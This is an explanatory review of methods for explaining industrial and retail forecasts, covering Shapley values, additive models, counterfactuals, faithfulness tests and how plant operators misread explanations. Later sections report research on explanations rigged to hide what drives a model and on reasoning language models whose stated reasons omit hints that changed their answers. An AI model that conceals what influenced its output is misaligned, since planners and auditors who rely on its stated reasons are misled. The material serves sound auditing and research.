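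A yearly average also hides the days when covariates matter most. Kreusel, Beichter and colleagues (2026), in *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, applied the same method to four pretrained models, including TimesFM-3, on nine sets of hourly data. Calendar inputs made up between 20% and 34% of the contributions on holidays, but at most 14% on other days. The effect of the same holiday also differed between models. In one set of traffic counts, the holiday input lowered the forecasts of three models. In the fourth, TiRex-2, the holiday and weekday inputs almost cancelled out, and the forecast was too high. A Shapley value measures how the holiday input changed one model's forecast, which may differ from the holiday's effect on traffic.

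Grouping hides when an input mattered. This is a problem in a pulp mill, where a change made six hours ago may matter more than a recent one. Zhao and colleagues treat each variable at each past hour as a separate input. Their 14 weather variables over 24 hours give 336 inputs and 2³³⁶ combinations, too many for any computer to test. Their program starts with every input set to its average, restores the real values one by one in random order, and records how much the forecast changes at each step. It then repeats this in reverse order and averages the results over many pairs of runs. The averages show which past hours of each variable mattered and how their influence changes from the first hour of the forecast to the last.

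However, the main version of TempShap divides the forecast's squared error among the inputs, rather than the forecast itself. A positive value means that an input made the forecast more accurate. Nobody can compute these values until the true outcome is known. They could help an engineer work out after a bad week which inputs had made the forecasts less accurate, but they can't help an operator decide what to do about a forecast of 34.

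### Models that add up readable parts

An additive model computes its forecast as a sum of parts, so no second method is needed to separate them. Prophet, a widely used program from Meta, adds up a trend, repeating seasonal patterns, and the effects of holidays and other known events. Its forecasts are easy to read but often less accurate, partly because it can miss interactions, such as a promotion that works better on a Saturday than on a Tuesday.

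Feddersen and Cleophas (2024), in *Hierarchical Neural Additive Models for Interpretable Demand Forecasts*, tried to keep the readable sum while letting neural networks handle the interactions. Their model for retail sales computes

forecast = level + Σ (coefficient × covariate)

The level is a baseline that one network estimates from past data. The covariates are factors the retailer knows in advance, such as the weekday, the price, promotions and holidays. A network estimates a new coefficient for each covariate and each day. The planner sees a line for the level with coloured bars stacked on it, one for each effect. In a hypothetical example, the level might be 200 units, with 50 more for Saturday and 80 more for a promotion, giving a forecast of 330. If the promotion is cancelled, the planner can see that it added 80 units and subtract them.

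The user decides how the model handles interactions by ordering the covariates. If the order is weekday, promotion, holiday, the weekday effect can't depend on the other two, while the promotion effect can depend on the weekday and the holiday effect on both. Any extra sales from having a promotion on a Saturday therefore count towards the promotion. In the load example, the equivalent would be always putting the day type first, which gives 20 MW to the day type and 80 MW to temperature. Shapley values average over both orders. Neither split is more correct, but a planner has to know which one is shown.

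This readability reduced accuracy only slightly. Feddersen and Cleophas compared their additive model with the Temporal Fusion Transformer, the kind of network that makes the Kappa forecasts in the Swedish study. The additive model was the most accurate of five on 76.5% of the Walmart sales series, while the Temporal Fusion Transformer was the most accurate on 70% of those from Favorita, a grocer in Ecuador. On data from a third retailer, the two were about equally accurate. Prophet was much less accurate on all three datasets.

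In one of the Favorita forecasts, the data listed no promotion on a certain day, although there were promotions on the days around it. Sales stayed high that day, as the Temporal Fusion Transformer had forecast. The additive model couldn't add a promotion effect because it multiplies the coefficient by the covariate, which was zero. For the same reason, it doesn't capture a promotion's effect on later days unless someone adds a covariate for it.

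The bars show exactly how the model reached its total, which is an advantage over post-hoc methods. But they don't explain why Saturday's promotion adds 80 units rather than 60, because a neural network calculates that effect. The effects also aren't necessarily causal. If a shop raised its prices whenever it expected high demand, the model might learn that higher prices increase sales.

### Weights in the Temporal Fusion Transformer

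*Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (Lim, Arık and colleagues, 2019) presents a network that produces information about its workings as it makes a forecast. The network contains two sets of weights that a developer can display.

Variable weights show how much the network uses each input. At each time step, part of the network gives every input a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network multiplies its internal representation of each input by that input's weight, adds up the results and processes the sum further. An input with a weight near zero therefore contributes little at that step.

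Attention weights show which past time steps the network draws on. Networks of this type usually have several attention mechanisms, each using different information from the same time step, so their weights are hard to compare. Lim and colleagues made all the mechanisms use the same information, so a developer can average their weights into a single pattern. Peaks in this pattern at 24 and 48 hours ago, for example, would suggest that the network relies on a daily cycle.

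The network produces both sets of weights along with the forecast, without extra computation. In the electricity data that Lim and colleagues used, the hour of the day had the largest variable weight, larger even than that of past electricity use. But the weights are always positive, so if the digester temperature has a weight of 0.4, the operator can't tell whether it raised or lowered the Kappa forecast. The weights also don't add up to the forecast the way Shapley values do. And the network has separate sets for past inputs and for inputs known in advance, with no clear way to combine them, according to the 2025 paper on sampling-free Shapley values. Researchers dispute how far such weights reflect an input's real influence.

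### Changing the inputs or the process

A counterfactual explanation states what would have to differ for the model to give another output. For a forecast, the goal is usually a range, such as a Kappa number between 27 and 32. Voets, Tercan and colleagues (2026), in *ConTex*, define the task as finding the altered input *x′* that

minimises *R*(*x′*, *x*), subject to *L* ≤ *f*(*x′*) ≤ *U*

Here *x* is the real input, *f* is the forecasting model, and *L* and *U* are the limits of the range at each step of the forecast. *R* measures the size of the change and the share of time steps it affects, so the method tends to select small changes to few time steps.

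Earlier methods ran a new search for every forecast. ConTex instead trains a second network on many forecasts, and this network can then propose a change in about 0.007 seconds. For each past time step, it gives a number between 0 and 1 for whether to change the value, and another for how much to change it. The user sees a heat map of the time steps where a change would do most to bring the forecast into the target range.

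The method shows which parts of the history the forecast is sensitive to. Voets and colleagues present it as guidance for action, but it alters past values of the series being forecast, and a grid operator can't lower last night's demand. The operator still has to work out what to do. The method also doesn't directly check that the altered history is plausible.

In *Counterfactual Explanation for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Exogenous Variables*, Kinjo (2025) alters the outside influences on a series, which ties the explanation more closely to decisions. The method minimises the squared gap between forecast and target, plus a penalty for large changes to the inputs. A user can restrict the changes to inputs the company controls, such as advertising but not the weather, and to the last few time steps. Kinjo applies the method mainly to past periods, where it can suggest how much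 more advertising would have been needed to reach a sales target.

A planner can change an input known in advance and run the model again. If next week's forecast assumes a promotion, the planner can remove it and see how the forecast changes. This works for any model that accepts such inputs, but it only shows how the model responds, which may differ from how the real process would respond. Suppose operators in the past raised the cooking temperature whenever the Kappa number was high. A model trained on their records may have learned to associate a higher temperature with a higher Kappa number, in which case its what-if runs would lead operators to the wrong correction.

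A process simulator avoids that problem because engineers build it from physical and chemical relationships rather than from records of what operators did. AspenTech, which sells the AI adviser AVA that Dow tested with mixed results, says AVA uses such a simulator. Chemical Processing describes a demonstration on the company's website in which a user asks why a crude oil unit is running below its target feed rate of 25,000 barrels a day. AVA takes a snapshot of the control software's state, then simulates changes to one variable after another to get as close to the target as possible. It presents the results as a ranked list, and the user can trace each option back to the simulation behind it.

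The EXPLAIN Project warns that simulators can't fully capture outside disturbances or the natural variability of a process, so operators can't fully trust the adjustments they suggest. A simulator also doesn't explain the forecast. If a stuck sensor causes a neural network to forecast a Kappa number of 34, a simulator that starts from the same sensor reading may recommend a correction that the pulp doesn't need.

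### Similar cases from the past

The pulp mill operators search by hand for a similar past situation, but software can do this in seconds. *In-Context Inpainting for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes a simple method. The program cuts the plant's history into overlapping windows, each with an earlier part for comparison and a later part that shows what happened next. A year of hourly readings gives 8,729 windows if the earlier part is 24 hours long and the later part is eight. The program rescales each earlier part and the current 24 hours to a common scale, calculates the distance between them (the square root of the summed squared differences), and picks the closest window.

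The screen can then show the past episode beside the current one. ABB and the mining company Boliden designed a dashboard for flotation, a process that uses air bubbles to separate minerals from ground ore. It displays a similar past situation together with plots of the current sensor readings. This suits people who already think in terms of past episodes, and it shows real outcomes, which attributions and counterfactuals do not.

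The measure of distance determines which episodes count as similar. If the rescaling removes the level of a series, a Kappa number rising from 27 to 29 matches one rising from 32 to 34, although only the second requires a correction. Two episodes can also have nearly identical sensor curves but differ in something no sensor records, such as the type of wood. An operator who knows about the wood can discount the match, but only if the screen shows the date of the past episode.

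If a separate program finds a similar past case, that case is extra evidence about the plant rather than part of how the model made its forecast, and it can even contradict the forecast. Some newer systems use similar cases to make the forecast. *Retrieval Augmented Time Series Forecasting* (2025) describes a model that looks up the most similar past stretch of data and uses what followed as an input. *ECHO* (2026) describes a program that corrects a pretrained model's finished forecast using similar past cases and the model's recent errors. Using past cases alone, it had the lowest error of the methods compared on seven of nine datasets, but on one dataset the original forecast was the most accurate. In such systems the retrieved case helps produce the forecast, so showing it to the user explains part of the forecast, though not how much weight the case had.

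### Explanations in words

A language model can put any of these results into sentences, or it can compose an explanation of its own, and the text may look the same either way. The sentence "Cold weather added 70 MW and the working day added 30 MW" could summarize a Shapley calculation, but a language model that has seen only the forecast and the weather could write the same sentence without any calculation.

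*From Theory to Practice* (Pfeiffer and Majlatow, 2025) describes an early-stage reporting system for factories. A forecasting model estimates how long production steps such as pressing or grinding will take. Separate programs compute Shapley values and plot how the estimate changes when one input varies, and the system stores these explanations. When a planner asks a question, a language model finds the stored explanations closest in meaning and bases its answer on them. The planner can also ask it to test a different scenario. Such a system can answer only questions that the underlying calculations cover. The language model may still misreport those calculations, but anyone can compare its answer with the stored results.

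Heiko Claussen, AspenTech's chief technologist for AI, told Chemical Processing that a language model asked to explain a controller without such support is "just making up something". Claussen was promoting a product that relies on simulations instead, but his point also applies to forecasts. A language model that can't access the forecasting model's inner workings or rerun it can only give plausible reasons why load or demand might be high.

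The distinction is harder to draw when the language model makes the forecast itself. *Learning Evidence-Grounded Reasoning for Context-Aware Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes CastReasoner, a system whose language model receives past readings, calendar information and a first forecast from another source. The model then reasons in text about the evidence and keeps, revises or replaces the first forecast. This reasoning may well affect the final number, but nothing measures by how much. The text might cite a holiday even if the forecast would have been the same without it. To find out, a user would have to delete the holiday from the input and run the system again.

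Many systems produce explanations that mix calculated results with text the language model composes. According to the survey *LLM Agents for Time-Series* (2026), a typical prompt contains calculated trends, seasonal patterns and model scores, sometimes similar past cases, and an instruction not to rely on patterns that the evidence doesn't support. *AlphaCast* (2025) describes such a system, which gives the language model a library of past forecasting cases and a set of calculated features. One paragraph of its output could combine a calculated trend with a guess about the trend's cause. To tell them apart, the reader would need a link from each number to its calculation, like the one Claussen says AVA provides for its simulations.

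### Why an uncertainty interval is not a reason

Many forecasts come with an interval, such as a Kappa number of 34 with a likely range of 32 to 36. The interval shows how far off the forecast might be, but not why the model forecast 34 rather than 30.

A model can learn to produce such a range directly. The Temporal Fusion Transformer predicts the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for each future step. During training, the penalty on the 90th-percentile output is 0.9 for each unit it falls below the true value, but only 0.1 for each unit above. The total penalty is lowest when the true value exceeds the output about 10% of the time. If the 10th- and 90th-percentile outputs are accurate, about 80% of true values fall between them.

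Another method, split conformal prediction, adds an interval to a model that gives only a single number. It tests the model on past cases outside the training data and finds a margin of error that covers, for example, 90% of them. It then adds that margin on both sides of each new forecast. Pfeiffer and Majlatow list this among the ways to produce a statement such as "8.2h ± 1.1h" for a cutting job. The planner learns that the job could take more than nine hours, but not whether the cause is the material, the machine or the queue.

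Two forecasts with the same prediction interval can be based on entirely different inputs, and one of them may depend on a faulty sensor. That forecast's interval may be too narrow, because the model computes it from the same faulty reading.

The Shapley formula works for any number that a model produces, so software could use it to explain the 90th percentile of a forecast or the width of an interval. The result might show that most of the width comes from an uncertain weather forecast, and a dispatcher could then wait for the next weather update before committing a power plant. Hertel and colleagues explained only the median forecasts of their pretrained models and left this extension to future work.

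## When an explanation misdescribes the model

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it describes what produced the model's output. A pulp mill operator could read every bar in an unfaithful explanation correctly and still be misled, because the bars include a sensor that played no part in the forecast or omit the one that did. The operator usually can't tell this from the screen, because an unfaithful explanation can look as reasonable as a faithful one and nobody has a list of what actually produced the forecast to check it against.

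### Two identical sensors

Suppose temperature sensors A and B sit side by side on a pipe and have always given the same reading. The model uses only A. Both now read high, and the forecast is 10 units above its average. How much of the 10 units comes from each sensor?

The answer depends on how the software fills in a reading that it withholds to calculate Shapley values. The interventional version draws a value from past data regardless of the other readings, while the conditional version uses only values that fit them. If the software withholds A and keeps B, the interventional version sets A to its average, and the forecast returns to average too. The conditional version fills in a high value for A because B is high, so the forecast stays 10 above average.

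| Readings the software keeps | Forecast above average, interventional | Forecast above average, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 10 | 10 |
| B only | 0 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |
| **Shapley values** | **A 10, B 0** | **A 5, B 5** |

In the conditional version, whichever sensor comes first gets the full 10 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 5.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that both answers are correct, for different purposes. They trained a model of loan defaults and then set each applicant's highest-ranked inputs to their average values, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much further when they ranked the inputs by interventional rather than conditional values, because interventional values credit only inputs that the model uses. Conditional values were better for finding genes. In a simulation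 where a drug response depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, conditional values ranked more of the 40 near the top, whereas the model tended to use only one gene from a correlated group.

An engineer deciding whether to act on a forecast needs the explanation that assigns 10 to A and 0 to B. Suppose a technician has reported a loose cable on B. An engineer who sees 5 and 5 may think half the rise depends on a doubtful instrument and send someone to fix B before acting, although nothing done to B can change the forecast. If the loose cable is on A, the engineer may think half the rise would remain without A, when none of it would. The 5 and 5 are useful to someone designing the next model, because they show that B carries the same information as A and could serve as a backup.

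*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that crediting an input the model doesn't use can also reveal that another input is a proxy for it. For example, a company that left suppliers' names out of its delivery-delay model might discover this way that the port of origin is a proxy for the supplier.

The weakness of the interventional version is that it uses unrealistic combinations of readings, here a high one from B with an average one from A. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) shows that these combinations force the model to extrapolate beyond its training data. This is harmless here because the model ignores B, but a network that used both sensors could return almost anything. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of such methods, notes that researchers have recommended opposite choices and that at least four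 definitions of a Shapley value are in use. So a supplier who says only that the software uses SHAP, the best-known family of programs for calculating these values, has not specified what the bars measure.

After next month's retraining, the model might also happen to rely on B instead, and the faithful answer would then be 0 and 10. Anyone comparing the two monthly reports would think the main driver had changed, even though nothing in the plant had changed.

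Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no method can avoid this. When inputs are interchangeable, equally good models rank them in opposite orders, so a method that keeps the same ranking for every model must misdescribe some of them. A method that is faithful to each model must either reverse the ranking between models or declare a tie. In their survey of 77 public datasets, rankings of average importance were unstable in 68%. Ranking inputs by their SHAP values averaged over at least 25 separately trained models brought the rate of reversals below 1%, but this average describes the whole group of models rather than the one that made the forecast.

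### When methods disagree

Data scientists often run several explanation methods on the same output and get different answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 of them had encountered this problem in their work. The researchers then compared six common methods. For a seven-input neural network trained on criminal justice records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings in multiple cases, so inputs near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement tended to grow with the number of inputs and the complexity of the model. This is a problem for forecasting, where a model may take in hundreds of past readings.

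In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed people who work with explanation methods pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

Some of this disagreement is legitimate because the methods measure different things. One may measure how a small change in an input would alter the output, while another divides the output's distance from a reference value among the inputs. Krishna and colleagues found that methods of the same type often agreed with each other and disagreed with those of the other type. Whether two explanations agree therefore doesn't prove whether they are correct. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This may make the models easier to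 explain, or it may only lead the methods to make the same mistake.

To find out which explanation is right, researchers need cases where they already know the answer. In *Hierarchical Industrial Demand Forecasting with Temporal and Uncertainty Explanations*, Kamarthi, Xu and colleagues (2026) created such cases by adding artificial patterns, each derived from a known outside variable, to real sales records, including Dow's. They then checked whether four standard explanation methods ranked that variable as the most important. On the Dow data, the methods did so only 16% to 39% of the time.

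The researchers then adapted the methods to Dow's product hierarchy, in which sales of single products add up to regional and industry totals. The adapted versions scored importance between neighbouring levels and multiplied the scores along the chain. This raised the range to 22–48% on the Dow data, and from 21–46% to 37–77% on Walmart sales. Some misses may have occurred because the forecasting model failed to learn the planted pattern, not because the explanation was wrong. Even so, a planner at a company with thousands of related products has little reason to trust the top bar on the chart without a further check.

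Software can also introduce errors when it summarizes an explanation. In *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, Kechyn (2026) explained a neural network's forecasts of grocery sales in Ecuador. For a product that was almost always on promotion, adding up the daily SHAP values could give promotions a total of nearly zero, as if promotions had no effect on the forecasts. Kechyn instead hid the promotion data and measured how much the forecast changed.

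### Explanations that barely depend on the model

Some methods produce much the same explanation whatever the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods that highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to an image-recognition network. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroyed everything it had learned, and computed the explanations again. Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, kept highlighting the same parts. The highlighting had looked convincing because it traced the outlines of objects, which a simple edge detector can do without any training.

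Other methods, including plain gradients, passed the test. Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to an input as that input moves from a reference value to its actual value, gave a mixed result. Its heat map for the randomized network still showed the shape of a bird, but it differed from the original map in which parts counted for the answer and which counted against it.

The equivalent in a plant would be a method that always highlights the most recent spike in a sensor curve. Operators would often find the highlights sensible, since recent spikes often matter, but they would learn nothing about the forecasting model.

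Later work has criticized the randomization test and applied it to forecasts. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passes when each image contains several objects and only one determines the answer. In *GeoXplain* (2026), attributions for the weather forecasting model Aurora correctly faded as the researchers randomized more of the network. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) also reports good results for Integrated Gradients on a different weather model. But new methods can still produce explanations that barely respond to randomization. With the method for image networks introduced in *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), randomizing the last three layers hardly changed the heat maps on two of three similarity measures.

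Passing the test shows only that an explanation depends on the model in some way. Both versions of the Shapley calculation could pass it and still give different answers about sensors A and B.

### What an attribution cannot tell an operator

Even when a positive attribution is correct, moving the input further in the same direction may not raise the forecast further, although people often assume it will. Suppose a model forecasts a load of 400 MW at the reference temperature of 15°C and 460 MW for tomorrow, when it will be 3°C. If nothing else differs, temperature gets +60 MW, and a dispatcher might conclude that an even colder night would push the load higher. But two models could both make these forecasts, and so give temperature the same +60 MW, yet differ at 1°C. One might forecast 470 MW, while the other might forecast 450 MW because a large factory has shut down during past hard frosts.

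Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their theorem covers methods with two properties. The first is that the contributions add up to the difference between the output and the reference value. The second is that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, the method scores each input by its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. For any attribution that such a method might give an input, and any way the output might respond to small changes in that input, some model has both, provided that the type of model is flexible enough, as neural networks generally are. Someone who knows only the attribution is therefore not guaranteed to do better than a coin toss at guessing the effect of a small change.

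The theorem does not show whether models trained on real data behave this badly, so the researchers also tested networks trained on eight standard datasets. They used attributions to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Methods based only on small input changes did much better on some tabular data, but no better on images. Linear models are an exception because changing an input has the same effect everywhere.

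Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again. In their example, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a model is sensitive to any of ten inputs, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. At the 0.14 seconds per forecast that Mistral reports for its Timestral models, these runs would take about 47 minutes. An operator who has a single question, such as what the forecast would be at 1°C, needs only one run.

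### Why a supplier's explanation is not proof

These faults can all arise by accident, but *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that someone could also create misleading explanations on purpose. Both methods explain an output by running the model on many altered versions of the case, many of which look unlike any real case. A model can therefore behave differently on real and altered cases, so that an input which decides the real outputs appears unimportant in the explanations.

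Researchers have mostly studied misleading explanations as a way to hide discrimination. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, describes models that discriminate while SHAP and LIME make them look fair. An industrial software supplier could have other motives. If its model missed an equipment failure, for instance, the supplier would benefit from an explanation that attributed the error to the customer's sensor.

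A supplier could mislead users without tampering with the model, because several counterfactual explanations can be valid for the same forecast. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out that a provider can choose the one that suits its interests. For example, if either a longer cooking time or a different reading from the supplier's own analyser would have brought a Kappa forecast into range, the supplier may prefer to show only the cooking time.

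Some tests can detect known tricks, but none can rule out every manipulation. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated the attack by Slack and colleagues and proposed a measure that always scored the correct explanation above the doctored ones. The researchers built their deceptive models to demonstrate a weakness, so their work isn't evidence that suppliers manipulate explanations. But because such manipulation is possible, a customer in a dispute needs to be able to use the plant's own data to test the model that made the forecast.

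### Language models that omit what moved the answer

Suppose a planner asks a language model for a demand forecast and the reasons behind it. The model has read an email in which the sales director hopes for a strong quarter, and the email raises the model's forecast from 11,000 units to 12,000. The explanation mentions only the season and last year's sales. Every statement in it may be true, but the planner doesn't learn that the email added 1,000 units.

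*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarizes the first demonstrations of such omissions, which used models that are now obsolete. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer supposedly suggested by an expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models' written reasoning did not mention them. In 2025, Anthropic ran similar tests on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

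Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights and found that they acknowledged the hint at rates between 39.7% and 89.9%. A newer DeepSeek model had the highest rate, so low rates are not inevitable. However, the final answer reveals much less than the chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that a hint had influenced. In 55.4%, the hint appeared in the chain of thought but not in the answer shown to the user, and in 11.8% it appeared in neither. A planner who sees only the final text therefore misses most acknowledgements.

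How information reaches the model also affects what its reasoning discloses. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models hints about a user's preferences, such as political or ethical leanings, and counted how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. In every model, the rate was lower when the hint came from a software tool than when the same text was in the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. The rate was also lower when the model had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes than when a summary stated it. These percentages may not apply to forecasts, but a forecasting assistant would receive much of its information through tools and raw documents.

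Stated reasons are sometimes more reliable than these results suggest. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. A model needs its reasoning less when a hint gives away the answer to a multiple-choice question than when it does a long calculation of stock levels, which might depend on every step. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An auditor who wants to know whether the director's email affected the forecast would still need the information that such reasoning leaves out.

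*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between unfaithful reasoning and incorrect answers, although unfaithful answers tended to be more uncertain. A planner could therefore find that the reasons given for a sound forecast were incomplete, or find nothing wrong with the reasons given for a bad one.

### The case for interpretable models

One response to all these problems is to use a model that needs no separate explanation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for this in 2019, at least for high-stakes decisions. Rudin reasoned that a post-hoc explanation can't match an opaque model in every case, because an explanation that did could fully replace the model. Rudin also disputed that, when the inputs have clear meanings, interpretable models must be less accurate. In the example with two sensors, a linear model would show a coefficient of 1 for A and 0 for B.

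The loss in forecast accuracy varies. On retail sales, the additive model by Feddersen and Cleophas was roughly as accurate as an opaque network, while Prophet was much less accurate. These comparisons date from 2024, so they don't show whether an additive model can match the best pretrained models of late 2026. Given the LiveHouse-TS benchmark results, a plant that chose a classical statistical method for its readability would probably lose some accuracy, and it would need a trial on its own data to find out how much.

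Switching to an interpretable design also means extra work for a plant that already has a working model. Kechyn points out that the plant would have to train, validate and install a new model, which is a lot to do if it only wants to know why yesterday's forecast was high.

Duplicate sensors are also a problem for interpretable models. The lasso, a common way to fit a linear model that uses few inputs, tends to choose one of two correlated inputs and drop the other. Caraker and colleagues show that retraining can reverse the choice. An engineer can see which sensor the model uses, but may wrongly conclude that the other carries no information. A related method, the elastic net, spreads the weight across correlated inputs, and Chen and colleagues found that this was better at showing which genes mattered.

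### Checks a buyer can run

The most direct check is to replace the inputs that the explanation identifies as important and see whether the forecast changes. Suppose the software attributes most of a Kappa forecast of 34 to three of a mill's 40 inputs. An engineer replaces those three readings with normal values and reruns the model, then repeats the test several times, each time with three inputs chosen at random. If the forecast falls to 30 when the identified inputs are replaced but stays near 34 when random ones are, the explanation has identified inputs the model relies on. If it stays near 34 either way, the explanation has failed. The same check would show that the model uses sensor A and not sensor B, because replacing A removes the full 10 units and replacing B changes nothing.

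Kechyn ran a version of this test on 30 randomly chosen grocery series. Hiding past data in the order given by the explanation changed the forecasts significantly faster than hiding it in random order. But the variation in this effect between series was about as large as the average effect, so the ranking may have been no better than random for some products. The test also covered individual past data points, not the grouped contributions, such as trend or promotion, that a planner would read. A buyer should therefore test the explanation in the form that staff will see, on many forecasts, and examine individual failures as well as the average result.

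The choice of replacement values can change the result. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) notes that researchers have used zeros and averages, among other values. Replacing a temperature sensor's reading with zero might move the forecast only because zero resembles a breakdown, so a reading from a similar but normal hour is usually safer. Sensors that duplicate each other need testing together as well as one at a time.

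Several other checks need some help from the supplier:

- Ask which version of Shapley values the software calculates, what the reference value is, and how many past cases it uses to fill in missing inputs. *Multistep and Multivariate Time Series Explainability with GradientSHAP* (2026), a study of wind power forecasts, found that many publications leave out this last number.
- Change one input enough to move the forecast, and see whether the explanation names that input.
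- Run the explanation method on a copy of the model with random weights. If the explanations stay the same, they do not describe the trained model.
- Retrain the model five times with different random seeds and compare the top inputs. If two sensors keep swapping places, report them as a pair.
- If a language model wrote the forecast, remove one document at a time and rerun it. Repeat each run, because the output can vary by chance. If the forecast drops by 1,000 units whenever the sales director's email is missing, the email influenced it, whatever reasons the model gave.

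## How people misread explanations

An accurate explanation can still mislead the person who reads it. A chart may correctly show that one sensor's readings raised a forecast the most, but an operator may conclude that whatever the sensor measures is causing the problem, or may stop looking at the other sensors. Such misreadings can lead people to rely on forecasts too much or too little, or to accept a sound forecast and then take the wrong action.

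### Taking importance for cause

In their 2024 study, Zhang and colleagues showed a forecasting dashboard to eight control room operators from a copper mine and six from a pulp mill. Two Temporal Fusion Transformers made the forecasts, one of copper recovery for the mine operators, who run flotation, and one of Kappa for the mill operators. The dashboard displayed each forecast with a matrix of the model's weights on the sensors, plots of the sensor readings, and bands showing how accurate past forecasts had been.

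Most of the operators didn't understand the matrix at first glance. Those who knew less about AI often assumed that an important variable had caused the forecast to change. They normally think about the process this way, looking for the cause when Kappa drifts. The EXPLAIN Project also notes that importance scores often reflect correlations, whereas operators reason about causes.

The pulp operators were puzzled that Kappa was an important input for forecasting Kappa. A data scientist would expect this, because the latest value of a slowly changing quantity usually predicts the next one well. But Kappa can't cause its own rise, and an operator can't adjust it directly. Operators also didn't see why the copper model's inputs included the day of the month.

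This misreading can lead to two mistakes. Suppose a flow sensor downstream of the digester ranks high because undercooked pulp flows differently. An operator who thinks the flow is the cause may adjust it and wait several hours, but Kappa still comes out at 34, as forecast. The operator was right to believe the forecast but chose the wrong remedy. The plant's records would show a change to a highly ranked variable soon after the forecast, with no effect on Kappa. Another operator may reject a sound forecast because it seems absurd that the day of the month affects copper recovery. This is under-reliance, and the records would show more rejected forecasts when an unfamiliar variable topped the list.

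Most participants at both sites also believed that the model would adjust the important variables by itself. A few thought it could directly change the chemicals in the flotation tanks or the H-factor, which combines cooking time and temperature. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the operators were thinking of the automatic controls they already use, and warn that this belief could make people passive. Such over-reliance would be hard to find in the records. If an operator sees a forecast Kappa of 34, waits for the model to adjust the process and gets pulp with a Kappa of 34, the log looks the same as if the operator had dismissed the forecast.

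Some operators misread the accuracy bands as limits within which Kappa or copper recovery should stay. If a band ran from 31 to 37, an operator might not act on a forecast of 34 because it was in the middle, even though the mill's upper limit was 32. Even after the researchers explained the bands, participants generally did not use them to judge how much to trust the forecasts.

In the same sessions, Brorsson and colleagues tested whether operators could use the explanations. They covered the forecast with paper and asked each operator to work out from the rest of the dashboard what the model had forecast. Only four of the 13 operators relied on the explanations, and all four had shown a better understanding of them earlier. The others looked at the sensors they normally use and predicted where the process was heading. All eight copper operators had trouble finding the information they wanted,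 and some of their usual sensors turned out to be missing from the screen. Brorsson and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the test, which is that someone who predicts the process correctly will also match an accurate model without having understood anything about the model.

Past examples can mislead too. In a later study at a pulp mill, Zhang and colleagues showed five operators a dashboard with the five closest historical samples in which Kappa had stayed between 27 and 32. The operators liked being able to compare the present with the past, but struggled to tell how similar the two were. A search for the five nearest cases always finds five, even when none is close. An operator who copies the settings from a poor match is relying too much on the explanation, and the records would show old settings reused in conditions they didn't suit.

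These two studies are valuable because few in this field involve the people who run such plants. But both used small groups, and the 2024 sessions took place in a separate room for safety reasons, with all the explanations on screen together. The studies show that experienced operators can misread explanations in these ways, but not how often this would change what they do during a shift.

### How one factor can draw attention from the rest

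*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment on how explanations affected real decisions at a public employment service in the European Union. Counsellors there assess each newly unemployed person's risk of being out of work for a year or more. From October 2019 to June 2020, counsellors at six job centres received a forecast from an XGBoost model, with a risk score and a rating of low, medium or high. They could keep the rating or replace it with their own.

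The researchers randomly assigned three centres, with 79 counsellors, to see the score, the rating and an explanation listing the six factors that had contributed most to the rating according to SHAP. The 77 counsellors at the other three centres saw only the score and the rating. In December 2021, the researchers collected data on who had stayed unemployed to check whether each final rating had been right.

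Counsellors who saw no explanations tended to lower the model's rating for graduates, which suggests that they believed a degree protects people from long unemployment. In the model's ratings, however, a degree was associated with a higher risk. The researchers therefore compared cases in which college education was among the six factors listed in the explanation with cases in which it wasn't. For counsellors who saw no explanations, the researchers worked out which factors would have been listed.

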